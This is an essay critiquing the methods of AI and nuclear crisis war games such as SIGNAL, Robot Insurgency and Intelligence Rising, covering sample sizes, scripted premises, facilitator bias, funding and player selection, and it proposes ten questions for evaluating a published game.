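In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) had 580 players in 115 teams, each advising a nuclear-armed state in a crisis with a neighbour. They varied whether a team could disable the neighbour's nuclear command system with a cyberattack and whether it learned that the neighbour could disable its own, so teams faced one of these conditions, both or neither.

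No team used nuclear weapons in the first, milder scenario. In the second, 21 per cent of the teams that could attack the neighbour's system and were safe themselves used them, as did 11 per cent of those that could attack it but were also vulnerable. No team in the other two groups did. This counts against the theory that vulnerable states will strike first out of fear, and Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence is the greater danger. But if the four groups were about equal in size, each had at most about 29 teams. If none of 29 teams uses nuclear weapons, the true rate could still be as high as 10 per cent.

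### An experiment on speed and verification

*Play to prevent*, a European Leadership Network commentary on AI and nuclear risk, urges governments, funders and think tanks to pay for more experimental games. A good candidate would test how the speed of AI progress and the ability to check a rival's programme affect the decision to attack it. This needs four versions of the same game, with AI capability doubling every seven months or every 89 days, and with or without the option to request an inspection. Teams of five would all receive the same warnings about a scripted rival. The main result would be whether a team orders sabotage or force before the game ends.

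Changing only the growth rate between versions of a game is hard. If the rival is four months ahead in every version, its capability lead is 1.5-fold with slow growth and 2.6-fold with fast growth. To keep the lead at twofold, the designer would have to make the rival seven months ahead with slow growth and 89 days ahead with fast growth. Players might respond to the gap in months or to the gap in capability, so the designer has to choose which to hold constant and state that choice in the report.

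Inspections cause a similar problem, because offering them gives teams an extra peaceful option. Teams that can't inspect should have a different peaceful option, such as a formal protest, that gives them no information about the rival. The organisers should also count each team under the version of the game they assigned it, whether or not it asks for an inspection. Teams that ask are probably more cautious to begin with, so comparing them with the rest would make inspections look more effective than they are.

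The number of runs needed depends on the question. The table is for organisers who want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

| What the organisers want to detect | Runs of each version | Total runs | Players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections cut attacks from 40 to 20 per cent overall | 40 | 160 | 800 |
| Inspections cut attacks by 20 points more when AI grows fast than when it grows slowly | 165 | 660 | 3,300 |
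| Inspections cut a rarer outcome, such as military strikes, from 10 to 5 per cent | 220 | 880 | 4,400 |

The first of these is realistic, since SIGNAL had more players. The second is the most interesting, because officials would like to know whether inspections help when time is shortest, but it needs about four times as many runs. After trial runs with language models, organisers could use their runs with human players for the first question.

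### Premises that return as findings

Most published games about AI are not experiments, and their reports can mislead in several ways. One is to present part of the script as a finding. In the second turn of Robot Insurgency, players learn that rogue AI agents are spreading around the world. The report later lists a way to counterattack such agents among the capabilities players wanted. The players may well be right that the government would need one, but the game is not evidence that rogue agents are likely. Smith and colleagues explain that they deliberately emphasised loss of control because people often describe the risk as very large.

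A reader can check whether a game's results only repeat its assumptions by crossing out every finding already stated in the briefing. CSIS gives the example of a game that begins with China committed to war and fully mobilised while American forces are out of position, which makes a Chinese victory unsurprising.

Practitioners can fairly answer that every game needs a premise, and that they are interested in how people reason once they accept it. This supports a report's conclusions about how players responded, but not its implications about the size of the threat.

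### Scenarios that change between runs

Smith and colleagues changed both the scenario and the options between runs to sharpen the discussion, and their report doesn't list the changes. Changing the game is sensible if the aim is to find overlooked problems, because a designer who sees that a briefing confuses people should fix it. But it makes results from different runs hard to combine. A warning sign is a report that mentions refinements to the game but gives only one total for all the runs.

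A worse problem arises if designers keep changing a game until they get the result they expected. Suppose groups would escalate 20 per cent of the time in any version. If the designers try three versions once each, they have a 49 per cent chance of seeing at least one escalation, and they may attribute it to their latest change. League and Dawson raised the stakes after their first game stayed calmer than they expected, but they described each version, as other designers should.

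### Facilitators' memory as data

The findings from Intelligence Rising come largely from its facilitators' memories. The facilitators were supposed to fill in a form after each game, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues had forms for only 17 of the 43 games. The missing forms could matter a great deal. For example, if 15 games ended dramatically, and the facilitators completed forms for ten of those and seven of the other 28, games with dramatic endings would account for 35 per cent of all games but 59 per cent of the forms.

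The three facilitators had exchanged lessons for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be. Readers should watch for reports that lack counts or don't say when the organisers wrote their notes.

Facilitators' memories still have some value, since a facilitator may notice hesitation or bluffing that a form doesn't capture. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also took useful precautions. A colleague who had not facilitated any of the games prepared reminders from the forms and led the exercise, and each facilitator wrote down answers before the group discussed them. Organisers can preserve such observations by asking facilitators to write a short account on the day of the game, before they talk to one another.

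### What funders and designers already believed

The three facilitators of Intelligence Rising also helped design it and wrote the paper about it. They made AI progress in the game faster than their own median estimates so that players would conclude that AI progress might be faster than they had expected. Players who leave with that belief have therefore learned what the designers intended to teach.

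Robot Insurgency's funders include Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, both major supporters of work on AI risk. RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings, and there is no reason to doubt this, but they can still affect which games get made. A donor who worries about rogue AI is more likely to pay for a game about it than for one in which AI progress stalls.

CSIS complains that it is not always clear who funds a war game. Its own article recommends using generative AI in games, and one of its three authors works for Scale AI, which sells AI services to the US government. The article discloses his job, so readers can take it into account. They should worry more about a report with no funding statement, or a series of games in which the same danger always turns out to be real.

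The designers' best answer is that people who take a risk seriously are the most willing to spend years studying it, and are sometimes right. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that real AI progress turned out closer to the game's speed than to their own estimates. That supports the speed they chose, but not the game's assumptions about how states would respond.

### Who played and who disagreed

Players can share the designers' views too. In at least 25 of the 43 games of Intelligence Rising, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. All five conference games took place at events for effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI risk. Such players can make realistic technical moves, but they may accept the scenario too readily. A report on a game should therefore describe how the organisers recruited the players and what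 jobs the players held.

In SIGNAL, games with more players who reported expertise or experience in national security had rates of nuclear use similar to those of other games. This suggests that war games don't always need expert players, but it doesn't show that senior officials would play like volunteers.

A report can make even a varied group look unanimous. The Robot Insurgency report often says that "participants" wanted or noted something, which could mean two people or all 12. It says that judgements often led to disagreement, and it describes one dispute in detail, over whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines. But it seldom reports how many players took each side. If a report about something as contested as AGI contains no minority view, the most likely explanation is that the organisers left it out or that players kept it to themselves.

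Practitioners may object that a game isn't an opinion poll, and that one person's good argument can matter more than the majority's view. If so, they have more reason to record the arguments the majority rejected.

### Ten questions for a published game

The table applies ten questions to the Robot Insurgency report.

| Question | Robot Insurgency |
|---|---|
| What was the game meant to find out? | Which issues, capabilities and plans matter in such a crisis. The report keeps to this aim. |
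| Who paid for it, and what did the designers already believe? | The report names its donors and explains why the designers chose loss of control. |
| Who played, and how did the organisers find them? | The report gives ranks for each run and describes recruitment. Many players already worked on AI policy. |
| How many runs were there, and were they the same? | There were four, with small changes that the report doesn't list. |
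| What did the organisers write in advance? | They wrote both turns, including the rogue agents. |
| Could an opponent respond? | No. The players' advice never took effect. |
| Who recorded the game, and who interpreted the record? | A notetaker recorded it. RAND analysts who had watched the runs chose the key issues. |
| Does the report give counts and dissent? | It often says how many runs raised a point, but rarely how many players agreed. |
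| Is there a comparison with one thing changed? | No. |
| Could somebody else run it again? | Only roughly, because the report summarises the scenario without reproducing the full briefings and options. |

Few reports would do well on the last question. CSIS cites a 2023 finding by the Government Accountability Office, the US government's auditor, that there are barriers to obtaining war game data. The Hoover Institution's *Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative* does better by publishing the materials that others need to host the International Crisis Wargame, the game Schneider and colleagues used.

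The Robot Insurgency report answers enough of these questions to be useful to people who write contingency plans, but it can't show how often officials would choose a response or whether that response would work. Its most prominent finding, that players needed to know who was behind the attack, also deserves some caution. The organisers withheld the attacker's identity and then invited players to discuss attribution, so the subject was bound to come up. A more informative finding is that players found their preferred responses to different attackers incompatible.

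One of the report's most useful ideas came up in only one run. Players pointed out that a rogue agent would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so the government would need another secure way to coordinate its response. If one group in four would think of this, a single run would miss it 75 per cent of the time, and four runs would all miss it 32 per cent of the time. RAND could test how much losing communications matters by cutting them off for half the groups in the second turn and seeing which of those groups' plans still work.
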